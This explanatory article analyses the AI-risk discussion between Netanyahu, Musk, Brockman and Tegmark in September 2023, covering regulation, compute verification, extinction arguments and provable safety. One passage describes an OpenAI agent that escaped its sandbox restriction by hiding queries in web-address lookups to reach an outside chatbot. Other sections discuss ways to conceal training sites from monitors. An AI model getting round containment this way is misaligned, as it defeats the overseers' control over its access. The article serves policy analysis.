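# Netanyahu's September 2023 conversation on AI risk with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Max Tegmark

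## How the meeting came about

On 18 September 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, held a public conversation about artificial intelligence (AI) at the Tesla car factory in Fremont, California. He spoke first with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and then with Musk and two guests: Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Viewers could watch live on X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. The men talked about jobs, monopolies, arms races and regulation, and about whether AI could end human control of the world or human life altogether. The transcription company Rev published transcripts of the two sessions as *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* and *AI Safety Panel*. Both contain mishearings.

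### The four speakers

Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015. He sat on its founding board, as the Jewish news agency JTA noted, and left in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to halt their most advanced work for six months. Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI, with staff from Google's DeepMind and from Microsoft. Its declared aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to Globes' *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations*. When he met Netanyahu in Fremont, he was both warning about AI and building it, though xAI was still small. Before the meeting, *AI powerhouse?*, in the Israeli business paper Calcalist, questioned whether Musk was the right person for Netanyahu to see, since Google, Microsoft and Nvidia already did extensive AI research in Israel.

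Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, told the audience that the company had begun in his apartment. He recalled that in the summer of 2016 the staff gave themselves three years to solve the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. An intern thought this was crazy and turned down a permanent job. Three years later OpenAI had GPT-2, a text generator that fell well short of the goal, so Brockman granted that the intern had been right. By 2023, GPT-2's successors had made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world. Brockman believed that AI could benefit everyone and that its makers had to limit the harm, but he opposed the halt that Musk and Tegmark had asked for.

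Tegmark led the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies and had published the March letter. He said on stage that he had founded it nine years earlier "together with Elon"; JTA described Musk as one of its funders. The institute's early work included a worldwide programme of grants for AI safety research, and Brockman had taken part in some of its activities.

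During the panel, Netanyahu praised one of Tegmark's books without naming it. It was almost certainly *Life 3.0*, which came out in 2017 with an endorsement from Musk. Netanyahu described a book about whether human or machine intelligence would spread into the cosmos, which is a theme of *Life 3.0*. *Our Mathematical Universe*, the title listed on Penguin's *Max Tegmark* page, is about physics. Netanyahu also joked that he was borrowing a page from the book and confessed to being "a species" in Rev's transcript, probably a mishearing of "speciesist". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recounts how Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a speciesist for favouring human beings over digital minds.

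Netanyahu was the only one of the four with no professional connection to AI. He told the panel that Israel ranked about second in AI talent relative to its population, and that he wanted the country "among the top three". He said he came because he had nobody to imitate. He told Musk that he could copy countries with successful markets when he freed up the Israeli economy, but that Israel had no model for cyber defence and improvised. He saw no democracy to learn from on AI either, and he intended to announce a national policy within a few months.

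### Superintelligence and the debate of 2023

Much of the conversation was about kinds of AI that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable humans. Musk, who uses the term "digital superintelligence", described it to Netanyahu as "an intelligence far in excess of the smartest human on earth" and asked whether computers or humans would then be in charge.

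Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, in which people survive but can no longer decide what happens to them. The worry comes from the observation that people dominate other animals through intelligence more than strength. If machines were more intelligent than people and had different goals, people might be unable to stop them. Most harms from AI fall outside the definition of existential risk. Netanyahu listed the disruption of democracy, the manipulation of minds, crime, uncontrollable wars and machines that control humans as parts of what he called the "curse" of AI. Only the last is an existential risk by its nature, though a large enough war could become one.

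Researchers had argued about AI risk for decades, but it became a matter for governments within about ten months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write passable prose on almost any subject, on 30 November 2022. It followed with GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023.

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, usually called the pause letter, later that month. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Tegmark, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio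 and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Tegmark said in Fremont that he thought Brockman had signed too, and Brockman did not correct him.

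The two texts asked for very different things, which helps to explain who signed which. The pause letter called on OpenAI and its rivals to stop something specific, while the extinction statement committed nobody to any action, so a laboratory head could sign it and go on training models. By the summer, people on both sides of the pause question, including three who would sit on the Fremont stage, had agreed in public that the danger deserved attention but disagreed about what to do.

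On 13 September, five days before the event, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. On the same day, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened a closed meeting on AI where senators heard from Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others. In Fremont, Tegmark cited von der Leyen's speech, and Netanyahu asked Musk what he had told the senators.

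### What each host stood to gain

Netanyahu returned to office in December 2022 at the head of a hard-right coalition. His government then set out to reduce the power of Israel's courts through a plan known as the judicial overhaul. Supporters said unelected judges had taken over decisions that belong to parliament, while opponents saw an attack on the country's checks and balances. By the time of his September 2023 trip, hundreds of thousands of Israelis had joined nine months of demonstrations, the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk accuses George Soros of wanting ‘destruction of western civilization’* (Fortune, 2023).

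Leading figures in Israeli technology were prominent among the protesters and warned that the plan would scare off investors. Calcalist reported that high-tech investment in the first quarter of 2023 was already 75% below the same quarter of 2022. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from politics, because technology investment had also slowed worldwide. Whatever the cause, the quarrel was awkward for Netanyahu, who had long presented himself as the builder of Israel's high-tech economy.

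Netanyahu had trouble in Washington as well. American presidents traditionally invite a new Israeli prime minister to the Oval Office, but Joe Biden had not invited him. JTA's *Netanyahu to meet with Elon Musk* gave Biden's reasons as the judicial overhaul and the far-right members of the coalition. Biden agreed to see Netanyahu only in New York, on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly. A commentator in The Jewish Chronicle argued that Netanyahu added the California stop as a ploy to draw attention away from protests and Biden's snub, which would otherwise have dominated the trip. Appearing beside famous inventors could also counter the impression that he was at odds with Israel's technology industry.

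Before boarding his plane, Netanyahu told reporters that he would also encourage Musk to invest in Israel. Sources in his office told Jewish Insider that he ideally wanted a research and development centre in the southern city of Beersheba (*Seeking partnership with Musk, Netanyahu treads lightly on antisemitism*, 2023). The subject did not come up on stage.

Musk was in a public dispute with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil rights organisation. The ADL and other monitoring groups had reported a sharp rise in antisemitic and other hateful posts since he bought Twitter and loosened its moderation. On 4 September Musk accused the ADL of trying to kill the platform with false charges of antisemitism. He blamed the ADL for a 60% fall in advertising revenue and threatened to sue it for defamation, though analysts attributed the fall to his own erratic changes. He had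 also "liked" a post launching the hashtag #BanTheADL, which The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu said set to meet Elon Musk in US* (2023) traced to an Irish white nationalist. A friendly conversation with Israel's prime minister would clearly help him counter the accusation that he tolerated antisemitism.

### Who proposed it

Accounts of the meeting's origin differ. Five people familiar with the situation told The Washington Post, which broke the news, that Jewish friends and supporters of Musk had been working for some time to quiet the criticism over antisemitism on X, and that the meeting was part of that effort (Cyprus Mail, *Israel’s Benjamin Netanyahu to meet Elon Musk amid antisemitism storm*, 2023). Musk rejected this, writing on X that the discussion "was planned several weeks ago and is about AI" (quoted in Fox Business, *Elon Musk to meet with Israeli PM Netanyahu*). A source in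 Netanyahu's delegation told Jewish Insider that the meeting grew out of three phone calls and occasional text messages over the preceding months. None of these accounts names who first suggested it.

Netanyahu and Musk had known each other for years and had discussed AI before the September quarrel, in a phone call on a Sunday night in early June. JNS's *Netanyahu speaks with Musk, Altman, drafting national AI policy* reports that Musk stressed that governments needed to understand both the opportunities and the dangers of AI, and that Israel could become a significant power in the field. Netanyahu announced afterwards that he would gather experts to write a national strategy. Rappaport's *Musk*, a report for the website United with Israel, quotes Musk publicly thanking him for "recognizing concerns about safety of digital superintelligence". Netanyahu spoke with Altman by phone the next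 day, although Altman was in Israel at the time and met the country's president in person.

These calls make it unlikely that anyone invented the AI theme as cover for a meeting about antisemitism. They do not rule out the Post's account, because Musk's allies may well have pressed for a public event once the two men were in touch. Netanyahu also seems to have wanted the factory as a setting. He flew 15 hours to California to see Musk there, although Musk was in New York on the Sunday to meet the Turkish president and Netanyahu was due in New York himself.

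### Plans and format

Netanyahu's office confirmed the meeting on Thursday 14 September. It said he would discuss AI with Musk and also meet other technology leaders, whom it did not name (Federman, 2023, *Israel's Netanyahu to meet Elon Musk amid accusations of antisemitism on X*). Israelis living in the San Francisco area announced protests against the visit.

Israeli newspapers expected a policy announcement as well. An Israeli source told The Jerusalem Post (2023) that Netanyahu was considering an AI directorate run from his own office. Calcalist reported in *Netanyahu set to announce establishment of Israeli AI directorate* that the new body would be modelled on Israel's existing cyber directorate. It would bring the state's scattered AI work together, with a larger budget, powers to regulate and a brief to speed up the use of AI in every ministry. The Prime Minister's Office declined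 to comment, and Netanyahu did not announce a directorate in either session.

Netanyahu landed before dawn on the Monday and met Musk briefly in private. The two then spoke before an audience made up almost entirely of Netanyahu's delegation, Jewish Insider reported. Their conversation lasted about 36 minutes, according to the time stamps in Rev's transcripts, and covered AI, free speech, antisemitism and, at Musk's request, the judicial overhaul. After a break, Brockman and Tegmark joined them for a panel of about 50 and a half minutes that dealt only with AI.

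Press reports give other lengths for the one-on-one session, most often 45 minutes, probably because of a delay at the start. The Jewish Press (2023) reported that the talk begins nine minutes and fifteen seconds into the recording on X, and adding that to the transcript's length gives almost exactly 45 minutes.

Some reports also give the wrong day. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could 'cannibalize' more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023), a Fortune article, puts the panel on a Sunday. The Associated Press story that Fortune had carried four days earlier gives the correct day, Monday, and has the stream starting shortly before 9:30 a.m.

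## What they said about regulation, an arms race and international oversight

Netanyahu compared humanity's position with AI to that of the Israelites at the edge of the promised land, when Moses told them to choose between a blessing and a curse. The blessings he listed included longer lives, medicine fitted to each person's genes, robots that care for the elderly and factories that end scarcity. Of the dangers, speed worried him most. People had centuries to adapt to farming and perhaps a century to adapt to industry, he said, but might have "just but a few years" to adapt to AI.

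He gave no calculation for this, and he was talking about how long societies had to adjust, not when superintelligence would arrive. Such a short deadline would be a problem for his own proposals, because international rules usually take longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

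### Netanyahu's three tiers

Netanyahu asked Musk what he would do as "unofficial president" of the United States, then set out his own plan, in which he divided the world into three tiers by how hard each would be to restrain.

Netanyahu's first tier consists of friendly, technically advanced countries, which he called the "like-minded smarts". They would agree on a code of ethics and conduct, much as countries already do for civil aviation. He thought this would be "pretty easy", though he said on the panel that these states would not want to share some things for security reasons. He was right that it would be easy, but neither of the agreements that followed obliges a government to give up a military advantage. Six weeks later the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In September 2024 the United States, Israel, Britain and the European Union signed a binding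 Council of Europe convention on AI that exempts national security.

The second tier is rival powers. Netanyahu credited 75 years of nuclear peace to mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and denied that treaties had kept nuclear weapons under control. Without a code of conduct for AI, he said, the major powers would face "mutually assured chaos". If one struck and the other responded, the exchange could set off "a runaway chain of events" in which everybody loses. He hoped this prospect would persuade them to agree on limits.

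Netanyahu considered the third tier the hardest. It contains rogue states, crime syndicates, "runaway corporations" and even individuals, like a James Bond villain on a private island. He asked Musk whether anyone could "police the planet" against them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear deterrence works only if a government expects that the country it attacks would know who launched the strike, have enough weapons left to strike back, and be willing to use them. The attacker would then be destroyed too, so it would gain nothing by striking first.

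The victim of an AI attack may not know whom to blame. Satellites and radar can trace a missile to its launch site within minutes, but a cyberattack can pass through computers in several countries, and criminals can use many of the same tools as states. Even physical sabotage can be hard to attribute. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the example of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that deliberate explosions had wrecked them in 2022, but it was much harder to establish who was responsible.

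The threat of retaliation is also less believable. A government can credibly promise to avenge a destroyed city, but it is harder to say how it would respond to months of manipulated news or a power grid that keeps failing. "Chaos" is vaguer than destruction, and a leader who expected to suffer less of it than the enemy might take the risk.

Deterrence also works only on people who choose to attack. It does not prevent accidents, and threatening a country would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its engineers' control. The superpowers still built tens of thousands of warheads under mutually assured destruction, which matters because building a superintelligence may itself be the dangerous act.

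In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter rivals from building AI that would give them dominance, by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Teague and colleagues point out that this threat depends on being able to find the rival's computers. Musk thought finding them would be easy.

### Heat from space

Musk answered yes to the question about policing the planet, at least for superintelligence. He said the intelligence sits in enormous data centres, not inside the robot as it seems to in films such as *The Terminator*. A 100-megawatt data centre gives off 100 megawatts of heat, which an infrared camera in space would pick up. Netanyahu compared this with nuclear weapons, saying that the scientists who design a bomb fit in one room but the plants that enrich uranium can be traced. He concluded that AI had "a definable universe, a small one actually, of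 capable actors".

The physics is sound, since almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. It is less clear that a dangerous project needs 100 megawatts. The power needed depends on the project's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) and on how long its builders are willing to wait.

A rough calculation shows how much waiting helps. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when the men spoke. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, at 700 watts each. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power needed, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Teague and colleagues' estimate is slightly higher, at about 150 megawatts for a site with 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips.

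An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, but no training run reaches that speed. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving progress during training, puts Meta's actual rate at 400 trillion (4×10^14) per chip. At that rate, 70,000 chips perform 2.8×10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 41 days. California's law on the most advanced models applies above that total.

Builders who took six months, or about 1.6×10^7 seconds, would need far fewer chips:

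10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 1.6×10^7) ≈ 16,000 chips

These would draw about 22 megawatts, less than a quarter of Musk's figure. More efficient training would shrink the site further. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of much smaller models, reports 558 trillion operations a second from each H100. At that rate, about 11,000 chips and 16 megawatts would be enough. The table uses Meta's rate and shows how the site shrinks as the amount of training falls.

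| Training compute (operations) | H100s needed for a six-month run | Power | What is visible from above, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2.2 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.22 MW | Equipment that fits in two shipping containers |

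The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by monitors. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts. Software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The detectable sites were recognisable mostly by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the buildings it serves.

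Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think monitors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The six-month run would need a number of H100s near the bottom of that range. A 10-megawatt site, right at the satellite limit, could complete the same training in a little over 13 months.

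Musk allowed for one hiding place, "maybe at the bottom of the ocean". Teague and colleagues tested the idea for a site with 100,000 H100s and found that heat would probably not reveal it. In their most extreme case, a current of 0.17 metres a second is enough to keep surface warming within 0.3°C, which is hard to tell from natural variation. Maintenance is the bigger obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs require somebody to unplug a part or clean it by hand. Monitors could also watch the shipyards that can make the pressure vessels and the 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

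### Checking an agreement

To check whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it, monitors would need to find the buildings and also know what the computers inside are doing, which heat cannot show. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that infrared satellites could be ready to detect working data centres in under a year, but doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from others. Cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts, could also be mistaken for AI data centres.

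Researchers therefore treat satellite images as a source of leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Baker's team would combine images with inspections of suspect sites and records from companies that supply data centres. They note that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even if a country split its AI development among small sites.

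The chips may be easier to track than their heat. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, however low an agreement sets its limit on computing. Tracking chips is closer to Netanyahu's comparison with uranium than Musk's infrared camera is. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even better records would leave around a million unaccounted for, over 60 times as many as the six-month run requires.

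Logs could show what the chips in a known data centre are used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record every computing job and publish the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, an agreement to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

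All these methods become harder as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer on whether AI companies could agree to limits based on how well a model predicts text instead of how much computing went into it.

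backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models might not include Anthropic's strongest, so the most dangerous abilities might still take more computing. That is a fair caution, but Nesov also expected training methods to keep improving. Under his assumptions, newer methods could match a model that had taken 3×10^26 operations with only 10^26.

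Proposed treaties differ widely on how much computation to allow in AI training. Of four that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would ban training above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit, but a violator could exceed the lowest using equipment that fits in two shipping containers.

Musk's answer also left out most of Netanyahu's third tier. A crime syndicate does not need to train a superintelligence to do harm. Unlike enriched uranium, a finished model is a file that can be copied, so criminals can steal it, or download it if its developer has made it public, and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Musk's point therefore applies to governments and large companies that build frontier models, not to people who misuse existing ones.

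### Musk's account of China

Musk told Netanyahu that Western leaders' main objection to regulating AI was that China might not regulate it and would then pull ahead. He said he had gone to China and argued to senior leaders there that if they created a sufficiently powerful superintelligence without enough care, it could end up in charge of China in place of the Communist Party.

The argument appeals to self-interest, which is what Netanyahu wanted for his second tier, and it doesn't depend on rivals trusting each other. It applies to any government that wants to stay in power, but it will persuade only leaders who doubt that their engineers could control a superintelligent system. Leaders who are confident of control may see superintelligence as a way to strengthen their rule.

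On the panel Musk went further, saying that after a long discussion the Chinese leaders agreed that regulation had merit and "immediately took action". China's internet regulator had already published draft rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, on 11 April 2023. Musk arrived in Beijing on 30 May, so the dates do not support the idea that he prompted the rules. He may have meant the final version, which came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The government also listed a general AI law among its planned legislation in early June, but a conversation a few days earlier is unlikely to have been the reason.

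The final rules were also looser than the draft, and they had little to do with superintelligence. They required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and providers whose services could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment. They exempted companies that developed AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could have trained a very powerful system for internal use without breaking the rules.

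By late 2026 China still had no general AI law. It relied on narrower measures, such as compulsory labels for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and a January 2026 amendment to its Cybersecurity Law that calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. In July 2025 it also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Musk was right that China would regulate AI, but its rules on chatbots don't show whether it would hold back from building superintelligence.

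### A referee or a drug trial

Musk wanted a national government agency to regulate AI. It would begin with a team that studied the technology, then propose rules, and only later enforce them. He compared it to a sports referee and to the US agencies that oversee food, drugs and aircraft, which the government often set up only after many people had died. He admitted that regulators slow things down and sometimes come under the control of the companies they oversee, but he doubted the public would want to abolish most of them.

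Tegmark's proposal was stricter. He wanted developers to have to prove that very powerful AI systems were safe before releasing them, just as drug companies must run clinical trials and convince experts that a new drug is safe before selling it.

Netanyahu asked, "Who makes the standards?" and whether it should be regulators or legislatures. Tegmark replied that in Israel, scientists already judge medicines with the government involved, and members of parliament do not. His answer addressed who should decide but not what they should measure. Drug regulators can count how many patients recover and how many suffer side effects, but in 2023 there was no agreed test that could show an advanced AI system to be safe.

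The comparison with drugs is also weak because an AI system could do dangerous work inside the company before its release, whereas an untested drug does little harm while it stays in the laboratory. Kaplan warns against AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight. This could happen entirely inside a company, so a check at release would come too late to prevent it.

Brockman did not endorse either plan, but he described a case where he thought government could help. OpenAI at first recorded how customers used its models so that it could investigate misuse. Customers disliked this, and OpenAI found that promising to delete their data immediately helped it win contracts, even though deletion made later investigation impossible. Brockman thought a rule that bound every company would prevent "a race to the bottom". He also wanted to leave today's applications and open-source work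 alone, and to seek "international answers" for the largest machines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the early stage of Musk's plan. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The legislature sets the duties and the companies write most of the technical standards themselves, which is one answer to Netanyahu's question. The law does not include the requirement Tegmark wanted, that companies convince the state a model is safe before they release it.

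The threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said it could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. A six-month training run of that size would be hard to find by satellite. A state regulator has an easier task because it can demand records from known companies.

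President Biden took a step in the same direction in October 2023, six weeks after the Fremont event, when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal oversight of new models has since depended on executive action, and Congress has not created the agency that Musk described.

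## What they said about extinction, provable safety, a pause and jobs

Tegmark wanted strict rules because, he told the panel, it was "very likely" that people would die out if they sat back to see what AI would do to them. He described two ways this could happen without anyone intending it.

### Two routes to extinction

One argument about extinction was that a smarter species displaces a weaker one. Tegmark's examples were the Neanderthals and the mammoths, which vanished after modern humans spread. Later, Musk remarked that people would seem to a computer to communicate as slowly as trees. Tegmark replied that trees that trusted their own cleverness to stop the loggers would not last long.

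The Neanderthals are weak evidence because archaeologists disagree about how much intelligence had to do with their disappearance, since their populations were small and the climate was unstable. They also did not design their successors, as people design AI. When Netanyahu pressed him, Tegmark added that the machines would have to be much more powerful than people and not share human goals. The argument therefore depends on whether engineers can give a superintelligence acceptable goals and confirm that they have done so. Two months before the panel, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had written that they had no solution for steering such a system, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

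The other route Tegmark described is competition. Companies that replace workers with machines beat those that don't, and the same goes for armies that hand decisions to machines. Eventually, countries that replace their prime ministers with AI might outcompete the rest. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but people end up in a world that is "not our future anymore".

This route leads first to a loss of control. Extinction would require a further step, such as machines taking land or energy that people need to live. The law also slows the process, because a company needs human directors and only a legislature could replace a prime minister with an AI.

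So far, people have handed work to machines faster than they have handed over authority. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI stressed that people still set the research priorities and judged the results. Tegmark's process would begin this way, but a company where people stayed in charge permanently would look the same. A clearer warning would be managers approving decisions they could no longer evaluate.

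### Identity, paperclips and the cortex

Netanyahu asked Tegmark to explain the danger of extinction, but his own worry was about the people who survive. He said that in the Bible, humans lose a garden where they could pick fruit without effort and must then work to live. In his view, they have defined themselves through struggle ever since, and machines able to do everything better would take that away.

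Brockman noted that people once thought a machine that mastered chess would have mastered human intelligence, yet chess was "the first thing to go". Millions of people still play it, which is some comfort, but a paid job is harder to keep once a machine can do it, because an employer wants the result and may not care who produces it. Netanyahu's concern about jobs is serious, but it gives no reason to think extinction is less likely.

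Brockman disputed the view of AI that many extinction scenarios assume. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns houses, factories and finally people into paperclips. Brockman said that was "just not the technology path we actually seem to be on". He said GPT-3 already grasped nuance and common sense, although it made mistakes that no human would.

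He was right that language models usually understand what people mean, but Bostrom's machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal it had.

An OpenAI agent showed the difference on a small scale on 20 September 2026. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, says the agent was asked to work out who had written an article while inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. When ordinary searches failed, the agent tried to connect to the internet directly. It then found that it could reach an outside chatbot by hiding questions in requests to the system that looks up web addresses. It tested the channel by asking for the capital of France, and continued after it received the answer, Paris.

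OpenAI had never authorised live internet access for the task. The agent had plenty of common sense about language and networks, and used it to get round a restriction. Nothing suggests it wanted to harm anyone, and identifying an author is far less serious than destroying humanity. Still, Brockman's point about understanding does not cover this kind of failure.

Musk ended the panel with a more hopeful comparison. He said the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, which produces basic drives, yet it constantly works to satisfy those drives. His example was how much thought people put into having sex for pleasure rather than to have children. He suggested that a superintelligence might serve people in the same way, even if they could not understand it.

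The example works against him. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people used the cortex to invent contraception, which satisfies the desire without producing children. A superintelligence that kept people "happy" could likewise satisfy whatever signal it had learned to pursue while ignoring what they cared about. The cortex and limbic system also have a common interest because they share a body and die together, whereas a computer need not share an interest with its users.

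Musk proposed speeding up communication between people and computers. A person typing sends perhaps tens or hundreds of bits a second, he said, while computers exchange trillions. Neuralink, his brain-implant company, might eventually close some of that gap and bring AI actions closer to human wishes, though only if the AI took those wishes into account. He called this a long shot and expected AGI to arrive first, because implants require such care.

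### Making AI prove that it is safe

Tegmark proposed solving the control problem by making AI systems prove to people that they are safe. He gave Netanyahu a "technical nerd paper" on the subject, probably *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which is dated 6 September, twelve days before the panel. Tegmark told the audience that a 300-line program could check any proof, and the paper cites a proof checker of that length.

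The proposal relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Testing a program on examples can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people would write the specification with help from AI, and an AI would then write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A short, separate checker that people understand would examine every step of the proof, and secure hardware would run only programs that passed. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker would reject any invalid proof, including one meant to deceive.

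This works because it is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. Suppose someone wants the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051. Trying each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 23 attempts to reach 83. Confirming the answer takes one multiplication:

83 × 97 = 8,051

Finding a proof can be enormously harder than checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time the 300-line checker takes grows only in proportion to it. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would be one of about 1.1 trillion candidates. Splitting the problem into two independent 20-step halves would cut the search to about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore hoped that AI would learn to break proofs into smaller goals, though finding a good place to split is the hard part.

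Netanyahu asked how anyone could know that a proof was beyond dispute, and later warned that it depended on nobody discovering "alien mathematics". Tegmark replied that the known limits on proof, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, matter for infinite systems, and every computer is finite. He is right, but even 1,024 bytes of memory can be in 2^8192 states, too many to check one by one, so a proof may exist and still be too long to use.

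Brockman hoped verification might let defenders in cybersecurity "win once and for all", but only if the mathematical model of the computer was correct. New mathematics would not invalidate a valid proof, but the proof could still turn out to describe a machine that differs from the real one. For example, Rowhammer, an attack that researchers described in 2014, can change data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading the data stored next to it. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would not rule out this attack.

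The main objection to provable safety is that "safe" is hard to define. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials, though even that would not stop a thief with a stolen password. It is much harder to specify that an AI must not harm people. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA-synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before making anything. Such a proof would need an accurate model of what a new molecule does inside human bodies, which biologists do not have. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in physical models among the challenges still to solve.

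Critics had raised this problem before 2023. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. This is a strong objection to the claim that proofs could guarantee human survival. It is weaker against the narrower aim of securing computers, which engineers can describe far more exactly.

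Tegmark's optimism about finding proofs has held up well. He said on stage that the field was "still in the Stone Age" because people did most of the work. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks them automatically, though people first had to translate the problems by hand.

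Verified software has advanced too. The 2009 proof that seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines, was correct took about 20 person-years. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Tegmark and a dozen colleagues gave ordinary language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean.

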